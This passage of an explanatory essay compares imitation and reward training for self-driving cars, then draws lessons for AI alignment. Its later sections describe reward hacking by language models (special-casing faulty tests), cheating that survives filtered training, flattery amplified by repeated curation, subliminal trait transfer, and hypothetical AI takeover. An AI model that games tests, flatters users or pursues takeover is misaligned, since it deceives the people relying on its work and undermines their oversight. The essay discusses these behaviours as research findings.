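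Xiaomi's engineers fixed these numbers, while GIGAFLOW's engineers chose only ranges, from which the simulator drew different weights for every road user. The policy receives its own weights as an input, so one network learned to drive cautiously with some weights and aggressively with others. Whoever deploys the policy picks its weights, much as an engineer who labels demonstrations picks the label at run time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning the weights to match "an ideal logged driver", but someone would again have to choose which driver the car should resemble.

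Engineers also shaped GIGAFLOW's behaviour by means other than the reward. A policy trained to weight early rewards more than late ones might run a long red light to reach its goal sooner, so the engineers kept every red light in training to 10 seconds or less.

Without further training, the GIGAFLOW policy beat the previous best system on each of three benchmarks. On one of them, which replays 44,097 recorded scenes, the policy had 187 collisions. The team judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In the GIGAFLOW simulator, with weights chosen for safety, the policy drove 3 million km on average between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police, but the policy shared the simulated roads only with careful copies of itself.

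On paper, both rewards are as lenient as many of those that Knox and colleagues criticised. With GIGAFLOW's highest collision weight, hitting something at 10 m/s costs 4 points, and reaching a goal earns 1. Counting only these terms, driving scores better than standing still unless more than one trip in five ends in such a crash. DriveRL's reward does rank a crash below parking, but driving still pays if just over three trips in four succeed. (This ignores discounting and assumes that a parked car keeps perfect soft scores.)

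Neither policy drives nearly that badly. Even a small penalty for crashing is enough to make a car avoid a crash when doing so has almost no downside. The size of the penalty matters when the safe choice has a larger downside, such as a long wait for a gap in traffic, and it is hard to tell from average scores how a policy handles those cases.

A very simple reward can also work. *CaRL* (2025) rewards a car only for completing its route, and reduces the reward or ends the run after an infraction. On a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, it scored 64, far higher than reinforcement learners with more complex rewards.

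Other groups have had mixed results with the GIGAFLOW approach. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, reports that an open-source version trained entirely on synthetic CARLA maps matches the benchmark performance of GIGAFLOW and DriveZero. This version can run the original training recipe on one GPU instead of eight. Sisask and colleagues used self-play to train cars on a map of Tartu, but these performed worse than GIGAFLOW on both benchmarks they tried, partly because the cars relied too much on others to cooperate.

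### Beating the recorded human

The main evidence that reward training can surpass human driving comes from nuPlan, a benchmark built from driving recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It scores each short drive from 0 to 100 by a formula that combines collisions, staying on the road, driving direction, progress, near misses, speeding and comfort. Testers can replay the human's recorded drive and score it by the same formula.

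*DriveZero* reports an average of 93.57 for DriveRL over three sets of scenes, each run in two modes. This version of DriveRL also tries out up to 64 actions in a brief simulation before choosing one. The replayed human averages 83.1, but this gap of more than 10 points is misleading, as the two modes show when averaged separately:

| Driver | Learned from | Other traffic replayed | Other traffic reacts |
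|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | – | 91.2 | 75.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | Human demonstrations | 85.0 | 78.3 |
| PlannerRFT | Demonstrations, then reward | 86.0 | 80.8 |
| DriveRL | Reward | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| DriveRL with search | Reward | 94.2 | 92.9 |

In the reactive mode, a simple car-following model drives most of the other vehicles, while the human's car repeats its recorded path. If the car ahead brakes where the real one didn't, the replayed human drives into it. The 18-point gap in this mode is therefore weak evidence about human driving. When the other vehicles also follow the recording, the human's choices fit the scene, and DriveRL leads by 3 points.

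DriveRL also trained on a reward similar to the test score. Both its reward and nuPlan's scoring formula cover collisions, leaving the road, near misses, speeding and comfort. An imitator trains to match human paths, so it scores well only to the extent that the humans did. DriveRL's lead is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning optimises a stated score better than imitation does, which is a narrower claim than that it drives better.

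NAVSIM's formula gives progress a weight of 5 out of 12, so the score can depend heavily on that one weight. DriveZero, the camera-based system that learns from DriveRL, scores 95.3 when trained with extra simulated scenes, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers.

| | Human | DriveZero with extra scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 100 | 99.2 |
| Stays on the road | 100 | 99.4 |
| No near miss | 100 | 97.3 |
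| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.3 |

Nearly all the points the humans lose are for progress, since $12.5 \times 5/12$ is 5.2. The machine collides more, leaves the road more and has more near misses, but it scores higher because it gets further. Without progress in the formula, the humans would score almost exactly 100 and the machine at most 99.2, so the winner changes at some progress weight between 0 and 5.

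*DriveZero* illustrates the difference with scenes where the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear, while the machine drives on. The formula deducts the same points whatever the reason for the delay. Some of these people were probably just slow, but others may have noticed something that the benchmark's labels leave out, such as a pedestrian about to step off the kerb.

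The NAVSIM formula has no term for stop signs either. If a full stop at an empty junction halves the progress term, an otherwise perfect drive scores 0.79, while a drive that rolls through can score 1. NAVSIM's training filter requires a score of at least 0.8, so it would discard the drive that stopped as the law requires.

### Distance from the human path

Engineers wrote these formulas because the older measure was worse. Early benchmarks compared the planned path with the recorded one and averaged the distance between them, a figure known as the average displacement error:

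$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - x_t^{\text{human}} \rVert,$$

where $x_t$ is the car's planned position at time $t$ and $x_t^{\text{human}}$ is the human's.

KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example in which this measure gives a dangerous path a better score than a safer one. The recorded human drives at 100 km/h. One planned path stays in the lane at 70 km/h, so the car falls another 8.3 m behind the human every second, and the error is 18.75 m. Another path matches the human's speed but swerves 1.8 m to the right and off the road. Its error is 0.90 m, about a twentieth as large.

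A simplified NAVSIM score ranks the two paths correctly, giving 0.70 to the slower car and 0 to the swerve. But it still deducts 30 per cent for the slower speed, although 70 km/h might be better in fog.

The displacement error favours imitators because many of them are trained to minimise nearly the same distance. It also measures plans only in situations that the human driver reached. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* states more generally that a low error on recordings is necessary but not sufficient for good driving. Switching to formulas like NAVSIM's removed the imitators' unfair advantage but gave a similar one to systems trained on the formula.

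### Imitation combined with rewards

Most developers combine the two methods, usually starting with imitation and adding reinforcement learning later. The policy that Lu and colleagues trained at Waymo in 2022 is an early example. The reward made it more robust in dangerous scenes, and the recordings of human driving prevented the swerving that appeared when the reward was used alone.

PlannerRFT first learns by imitation and then trains on a reward. In the nuPlan table, it scores 1.0 and 2.5 points higher than Diffusion Planner, a similar system that only imitates, but far below DriveRL. PlannerRFT and Diffusion Planner come from different teams, so the reward may not account for the whole difference between them.

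Human demonstrations can be combined with rules and rewards in other ways. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) trains one network on both human demonstrations and the judgements of rule-based programs that check traffic rules, collisions and comfort. It scores 91.0 on NAVSIM, 3.8 points below the human drivers. *CarPlanner* (2025) uses the expert's drive in the reward that guides its reinforcement learner. The paper reports that this is the first reinforcement learner to beat the best imitation-based and rule-based planners on nuPlan.

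NVIDIA also trained Alpamayo 1 first by imitation and then on a reward. One part of that reward penalises distance from the human path, so, like the displacement error, it can penalise a harmless change of speed more than a swerve off the road. The separate collision penalty corrects this only if the swerving car hits something.

Neither a huge curated dataset nor a reward stage guarantees a better score. KE:SAI trained a small camera-based policy by imitation alone, on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, in less than a day. The policy beat NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and its successor 1.5 in AlpaSim, a simulator that redraws the camera view after each action and penalises collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress. Alpamayo 1 used 80,000 hours of curated data, about 44 times as much. The systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that NVIDIA's curation or reward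 lowered its scores.

KE:SAI attributes its result largely to which inputs the network receives at each stage of training. In most recordings the car's current speed predicts its future speed very well, so an imitator can learn to hold its speed and brake too late when the car ahead slows. KE:SAI therefore hides the car's speed from the network until the network has learned to interpret the camera images. A developer could also try to fix this by giving more weight to clips with braking, as Qualcomm did, but KE:SAI's approach doesn't favour any kind of driving over another.

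Some researchers start with reward training and add a little human data. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. It gives cars in self-play an extra reward for behaviour that a large imitation-trained model scores as human-like. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* uses a small amount of human driving data for the same purpose.

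Copies of one policy can agree on who goes first at a junction in a way that still confuses human drivers. Imitation can learn the human conventions from how people drive, so nobody has to write them down. This is probably imitation's best remaining practical advantage, though it seems to need only a small amount of data. However, GIGAFLOW scored 0.62 on a Waymo test of realism without any human data, ahead of several systems trained on recordings.

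*TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation terms can also hold a policy back, because they keep it close to the recorded behaviour when self-play could find something better. Its sequel, *TerraTransfer++* (2026), takes only maps from nuPlan and does not use even the recorded starting positions and goals that DriveRL uses.

### The same network with different demonstrations

Comparisons between whole systems can't isolate the effect of the demonstrations. *DriveZero* includes an experiment that comes closer. The camera-based system doesn't learn by trial and error. It clones paths that DriveRL produces for 100,000 recorded scenes, which makes it an imitator whose expert is a reward-trained policy. The developers trained the same network on human paths instead:

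| Paths the network imitates | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Human | 93.9 |
| DriveRL's | 93.6 |
| DriveRL's, with added destinations | 94.4 |

For the same scenes, the recorded human paths were slightly better than DriveRL's. DriveRL's paths did better only after the developers also used it to generate paths to other destinations from the same starting points, which a recording can't provide. The reward-trained expert was useful here mainly because it can produce paths to new destinations, and less because it drives better than people do.

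The most careful comparisons of curation methods come from robot arms, and they suggest that the criterion for selecting demonstrations matters a great deal. *CUPID* (2025) uses success at the robot's task as the criterion. It trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs the policy on the task, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to success or failure. The engineers then drop the harmful demonstrations. In this case selection does optimise a reward, as premise 2 claims, because the engineers choose demonstrations by their estimated effect on expected return.

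Selecting demonstrations by how good they look is less reliable. *CUPID* found that choosing them by intuitive measures of quality sometimes produced worse policies than choosing at random. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) examined common measures such as smoothness and found that scores based only on the recorded actions don't detect the structural defects that make policies worse.

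Li Auto's standard for good drivers seems to have the same weakness, because it counts harsh braking and sudden steering, which are sometimes the right response.

*CuraEval* (2026) tests curated sets of robot demonstrations against random subsets of the same size, simple rules of thumb and the full dataset. One sophisticated measure of smoothness mostly tracked the demonstration's length. No curated set beat the full dataset by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple comparisons, and an apparent benefit reversed when the evaluation protocol changed. Curation may still save training time if a smaller set does about as well.

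The clearest gain in driving is still Waymo's 15 per cent cut in collisions, where training data were selected using predictions of crashes and near crashes.

Reinforcement learners also benefit from selective data. GIGAFLOW discards about 80 per cent of its own simulated experience, keeping the moments in which an action turned out noticeably better or worse than expected. In smaller training runs, a policy trained without this filter levelled off at a substantially lower score on a CARLA benchmark than one trained with it, and failed to reach up to 5 per cent of its goals in time. The filter keeps mistakes as well as successes, and the reward distinguishes between them. A filter can therefore improve driving a good deal without encoding any view of how a car should drive.

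### What stopping at red lights costs

Benchmarks define good driving differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light almost as much as hitting another car, while nuPlan doesn't penalise running red lights. Doing so can even raise a car's nuPlan score, because the formula rewards progress and penalises hard braking. Averaging several benchmarks doesn't avoid the problem, since the average also depends on how each one is weighted, as KE:SAI notes.

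In a smaller training setup, Xiaomi's engineers compared a policy that received traffic-light information with one that was also rewarded for obeying the lights. The reward cut red-light violations from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, counting only scenes in which the human driver had obeyed the light. It also lowered all six nuPlan scores, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points and by 1.9 on average. The DriveRL policy that outscored the human driver has no such reward. Without its search step, it leads the human by only 2.0 points when other traffic follows the recording, so a similar loss would remove nearly all of that lead.

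A developer who chose between the two policies by nuPlan score would pick the one that runs more red lights. More scenes or a larger simulator wouldn't change that, because the formula doesn't count red-light violations. If nuPlan gave zero points to any drive that ran a red light, the more law-abiding policy would gain up to 1.85 points on the other, and the two would score about the same. For it to score clearly higher, someone would have to decide that running a red light deserves a larger penalty.

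## What this means for imitation as a way to align AI systems

Some AI safety researchers have proposed imitation as a general way to make AI systems safe. If a system does only what a person would do in its place, it should be about as safe as that person, and nobody has to write down what people value. Developers of language models already train on selected demonstrations, so the dispute over curated driving data applies to their work too. But they often select over many rounds from answers the model itself wrote, which weakens the protection imitation gives.

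### The case for copying people

In *Against mimicry*, a post from his blog on AI control, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place.

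*Just Imitate Humans?*, an online post, suggests collecting data from a group of people who live in a house with a computer, look at text, images and videos, and respond at the keyboard. Developers would train a policy on these responses and then freeze it. They could run many copies at much faster than human speed, and perhaps use them to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. In the comments, the post's author argues that a slightly wrong value matters less in an imitator than in a reinforcement learner, because a model of a person would have to be extremely inaccurate to place no value on human life, whereas a single oversight can leave human life out of a written reward.

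*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies the same reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitator that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six objections. One, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that predicting people well requires decisions about what to pay attention to, so a good imitator may contain a part that pursues accurate prediction as a goal, and most goals are easier to reach with control over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have visibly affected only the calculation it belongs to. They argue that the simplest model of what those choices do therefore covers only that calculation, so the part has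 no reason to try to act on the world.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises a more general worry. Human decisions come from planning, so a system that imitates them well probably learns to plan, and it might plan for the wrong goals. *Just Imitate Humans?* offers the reply that the data would rule this out, because a powerful planner with inhuman goals would predict attempts to take over the world, and the people in the data make none. The critic who raised the worry thought this a very good argument, but doubted that it holds for neural networks. A network might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, and be dangerous in between.

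The recordings also don't show what people would do with total control over humanity, the situation that matters most, because nobody has ever had it. So the reply works best for systems that stay in positions roughly like those people have held.

One remedy is for the imitator to ask for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and asks for help the rest of the time. Suppose one model of a driver predicts a full stop 40 per cent of the time and a rolling stop otherwise, while another predicts each half the time. The imitator makes a full stop 40 per cent of the time, makes a rolling stop 50 per cent of the time, and asks the driver the remaining 10 per cent. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events that are unlikely when the demonstrator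 acts stay unlikely, within a stated limit, when the imitator does, and that requests for help become rare.

Earlier guarantees assumed that the world restarts after a failure, as if a crashed car were always replaced, but this one doesn't. In a toy simulation, an imitator took over restaurant recommendations for three clients who would quit if their tastes were ignored. Over 20 runs, each with roughly 12,000 requests, it asked for help an average of 487 times and lost no clients. However, it considered only about half a million possible demonstrators, far fewer than the ways a real person might behave.

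### When the machine can't do what the person did

Christiano ultimately rejects simple imitation because machines and people have different abilities. In his example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95 per cent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 per cent. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as a person does. By several standard measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time. The divergence of that policy from the person's is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, while the divergence of any policy that sometimes stacks slowly is infinite, because the person never stacks slowly.

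A heavy truck trained on recordings of cars could have the same problem. If most drivers accelerate hard to join a motorway and a few stop at the end of the slip road, the truck can match only the few who stop. Its owner would want it to wait for a larger gap and join slowly, which no recorded driver did.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests having the person demonstrate the task in a way the machine can copy. A second AI system tries to tell the person and the machine apart. Each tries to be mistaken for the other, though the person must still do the task properly. This limits the machine to methods that both can use, and there may be none, as when one can only walk and the other can only crawl. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* adds that researchers already do something similar implicitly when they choose which tasks to demonstrate. That is also curation, but they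 select for what the machine can do, without necessarily ranking one human way of doing a task above another.

Christiano (2016) expected in *How common is imitation?* that as systems improved, imitation methods might "simply stop working" and need replacing or supplementing, but would not become dangerous. Language-model developers have supplemented imitation with selection and reward.

### Choosing among a language model's answers

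Chatbot training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects questions with good answers and trains the model to give those answers high probability. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that this is behaviour cloning. When the developer keeps only the best answers, it is curated imitation, and training on them raises a lower bound on a reward, as training on filtered driving data does.

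Zeng and colleagues also recovered a reward model from the demonstration answers alone, without asking anyone to compare answers. The model could score the quality of answers that were not in its training data. As with driving data, researchers would need the answers the developer rejected to separate the writers' values from the developer's selection.

The selection often continues after the first round. An image generator may offer four pictures for each request, and the ones users pick may end up in the training data of a later model. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when this repeats. A model generates $K$ outputs, and a curator picks one of them, choosing output $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ measures how much the curator likes it. Each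 new model trains only on the picks from the previous model's outputs.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ rises every round until the model produces only the outputs that curators like best. Among those, it keeps the proportions it started with. No step of the training computes a reward or shows the model a rejected output, yet the result is the one that a reward maximiser would reach. The theorem assumes that:

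- the curators' preferences stay fixed and follow the formula above;
- there is a highest level of liking, and the first model already reaches it sometimes;
- each new model reproduces the distribution of picks exactly.

When curators choose from a very large number of outputs, $t$ rounds give

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{\,t\,r(x)}.$$

This is the best policy for reward $r$ with a divergence penalty of $\beta = 1/t$, so the penalty for diverging from the original model shrinks with each round. Suppose 0.5 per cent of a chatbot's answers flatter the user, and people offered one flattering and one plain answer choose the flattering one nine times out of ten. In this limit, even if nobody decides that the chatbot should flatter people, the share of flattering answers rises to 4 per cent after one round, 29 per cent after two, 79 per cent after three and 97 per cent after four.

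Choosing from fewer options slows this down, because with $K$ options no output can become more than $K$ times as common in one round. With four options, three rounds could raise flattery to at most 32 per cent.

Returning to the original data in every round slows it much more. If a share $f$ of the training examples consists of curated outputs and the rest is original data, no output can ever become more than

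$$\frac{1-f}{1-fK}$$

times as common as it was at the start, as long as $fK$ is below 1. (The logarithm of this number is the limit that Ferbach and colleagues prove for the divergence.) With four options and one training example in six curated, the limit is 2.5, so flattery never exceeds 1.25 per cent, however many rounds follow.

They tested both cases on small pictures of ten kinds of object. When the curator was a program that favoured aeroplanes, the model soon produced almost only aeroplanes. When the program favoured pictures it could classify confidently, the mix of objects also became increasingly uneven, because some kinds are easier to classify. Adding original pictures kept the mix roughly even, while the average reward still rose.

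Later work relaxes the assumptions about the curators. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data does not protect a model from curators who deliberately choose badly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) allows people's preferences to change as they see the model's output, so the loop has no fixed human standard to converge on.

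### From repeated filtering to reinforcement learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a checking program gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Each answer's score is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

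and training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If 2 answers out of 10 are correct, each correct one scores +2 and each wrong one −0.5. If 8 are correct, the scores are +0.5 and −2.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) show in *RL in Name Only?* that this amounts to repeated fine-tuning on filtered answers. Every word in an answer receives the same score, so the score can be factored out of the sum as a single weight on the whole answer. Correct answers in the group get a positive weight and wrong answers get a negative one. The derivation omits GRPO's penalty for diverging from the original model, which other researchers have found to have little effect on performance. It also assumes that each update is too small to trigger GRPO's limit on large changes. On school mathematics and number puzzles, repeated filtered fine-tuning on both correct and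 wrong answers did about as well as GRPO.

GRPO's negative weights let the model learn from answers that an ordinary filter would drop. Like a filter, though, GRPO depends on the model's existing behaviour. If all ten answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question.

The result also depends on features of language tasks that driving lacks. A text changes only when the model adds a word, so the effect of adding a given word is certain, and the whole answer can be given a single score at the end. In driving, other people respond unpredictably, and it matters whether a crash was caused by the last turn or by the lane change before it. GRPO's resemblance to filtering therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning for driving is also filtering.

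For language models, though, developers can move gradually from imitation to reinforcement learning. They can filter answers that people wrote, then filter the model's own answers, repeat this, and eventually use the wrong answers as well. The protection against forgotten values shrinks along the way. A filter that keeps 10 per cent of demonstrations can make an unnoticed harm at most 10 times as common. If the developer trains the model on the result, generates new answers and again keeps 10 per cent, the limit becomes 100 times, and a third round makes it 1,000. A fault in one answer out of 10,000 could then appear in one out of 10.

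| Training method | Who produces the examples | Most that an unnoticed harm can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | People | No growth |
| One filter that keeps 10% | People | 10 times |
| Three such filters in a row | People, then the model | 1,000 times |
| Many rounds of reward training | The model | No useful limit |

Harm grows this much only if every round increases it. This is more plausible than three independent accidents, because the same curators with the same blind spot often judge every round. Small increases also compound. If each of 200 updates makes a fault 5 per cent more common, the fault becomes about 17,000 times as common, although no single update looks alarming.

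### Traits that survive a filter

The calculations so far assume that a model learns only what its selected examples show, but experiments on language models have found cases where it also learns something else.

Cloud and colleagues reported a phenomenon called *subliminal learning* in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out every reply that contained anything but numbers in the right format. A "student" model trained on the remaining lists may then name the cat as its favourite animal, although it was never given the instruction and the lists don't contain the word "cat".

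Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. The trait passed on best with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole network. The effect also depended on context. One model named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 per cent when the test began with the same standard introduction as the training examples, and in about 13 per cent without that introduction.

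Other results suggest the effect is more than a curiosity. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tried eight new kinds of training task, and the teacher's preference passed to the student in all of them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases of ordinary text instead of numbers. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted that preference. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers have also passed on hidden traits by selecting data.

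This doesn't contradict the formula for the implicit reward, which gives the ideal policy only in situations that the data cover, such as continuing a list of numbers. The formula doesn't determine how a network answers a question about its favourite animal. That answer depends on how training on numbers happens to change the rest of the network.

The evidence for paraphrases comes only from pairs where teacher and student are the same model, and results for different models are mixed. Recordings of human drivers should therefore carry little of this risk. A company that trains new driving models on its older models' driving, as Waymo does, has more reason to check for the risk.

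*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes a more direct problem for filters. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in a score instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that handles one faulty test as a special case. The experimenters gave a model programming problems and an instruction that encouraged reward hacking. They then removed every solution that did so and trained models on the rest, without the instruction. This training could still make the models more inclined to reward hack.

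The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. The experimenters report that half of the reasoning texts mention a test, and 32 per cent state an intention to pass the tests, so training on an honest solution also reinforced the habit of thinking about the tests. The dataset had only 146 examples, which let an experimenter check many by hand and remove two or three tricks that the automatic judge had missed.

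The size and direction of the effect varied. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. Every model ended up cheating more than it did after training on honest solutions with the instruction left in. Commenters asked for a test with the reasoning removed, which would show more clearly whether the reasoning caused the effect.

The instruction attached to an example works like a label, and developers can also use it to reduce misbehaviour. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* has a model answer under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour, then trains it on those answers as if the instruction had permitted misbehaviour. This reduced several kinds of cheating even though the training signal was still faulty.

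Researchers at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Driving logs record what drivers did but not what they were thinking, so a filter that checks conduct is likely to miss less. Training a model on written reasons as well as paths, as NVIDIA does, makes the problem more likely.

### What driving has that other tasks lack

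Some conclusions from driving apply directly to other AI systems. Selection multiplies the probability of existing behaviour, strict selection magnifies accidental correlations, and anything a curator overlooks does limited damage in a single mild round of selection. Three features of driving make these facts reassuring, but other settings often lack them.

**Demonstrators.** Li Auto could discard 97 per cent of its owners and still have about 24,000 careful drivers to copy, but a developer who wants a proof that no mathematician has found has nobody to copy. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano proposes imitating a person who works with AI assistants, then giving that person the improved system as the next assistant. This could extend imitation beyond unaided human ability. But after a few rounds, much of the demonstrated behaviour comes from machines, which weakens the reassurance that the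 system only does what a person would do.

A developer who filters driving demonstrations for full stops can point to a traffic law, and a court or regulator can disagree. No comparable code covers how frankly a chatbot should discuss a user's business plan, so the standard depends on the taste of the curators, who may not be typical. Ferbach and colleagues cite the documentation of one dataset of rated images, which warns that its raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

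Driving mistakes usually show up quickly. A car that brakes too late soon has a near miss, but a mistake in medical advice or in a long computer program may not show for years, and until then curators can only choose what looks right. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers contain an error that no curator can see, and that the error makes an answer read more smoothly, so curators prefer it to a correct answer two times out of three. If curators choose among many answers in each round, the share of wrong answers rises to 18 per cent after one round, 78 per cent after five and 99 per cent after ten. In driving, crashes would probably have exposed the problem before the tenth round.

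Imitation has one advantage that is larger outside driving. Human drivers do crash, so filtering their demonstrations can multiply the rate of crashes. But no person has ever taken over the world, so no filter can raise the rate of that above zero. This argument requires an accurate imitator, since even a small error in a model can give some probability to things no person has done. It also doesn't rule out fraud, manipulation or malicious software, because human records contain many examples of them.

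### A useful restraint or a hidden reward

The case for curated imitation as a restraint is strongest when a developer selects only once, and mildly, from what people wrote or did. Values the developer forgot to specify then mostly stay at their human level. A developer who needs several rounds of selection can keep most of the training data human, which keeps a fixed limit in place. Neither measure requires anyone to foresee what might go wrong.

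The opposing argument is that the word "imitation" obscures the effect of repeated selection. Ferbach and colleagues proved that a developer who keeps choosing among a model's answers ends up optimising the choosers' preferences. The developer is then doing what a reward designer does, but without a formula that anyone can read. GRPO with a published checking program is therefore easier to criticise than ten rounds of picks by anonymous raters. Subliminal learning further weakens the case for filters, since even a complete record of the picks might not reveal everything the model learned from them.

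Each argument holds for different systems. Cohen and colleagues described all the leading language models of 2024 as reinforcement learners tied to a purely predictive model, so the strong form of the restraint, which depends on using only selected human data, did not apply to them. For a system that does rely on selected data, the fraction kept in each round and the share of fresh human data are more informative than the name of the method. Two developers could both truthfully say that they fine-tune on curated demonstrations. One might keep the better half of a set of human-written answers and train on it once, which can at most double an unnoticed harm. The other might keep the better half of the model's own answers ten times in a row, which can multiply the harm by as much as 1,024.
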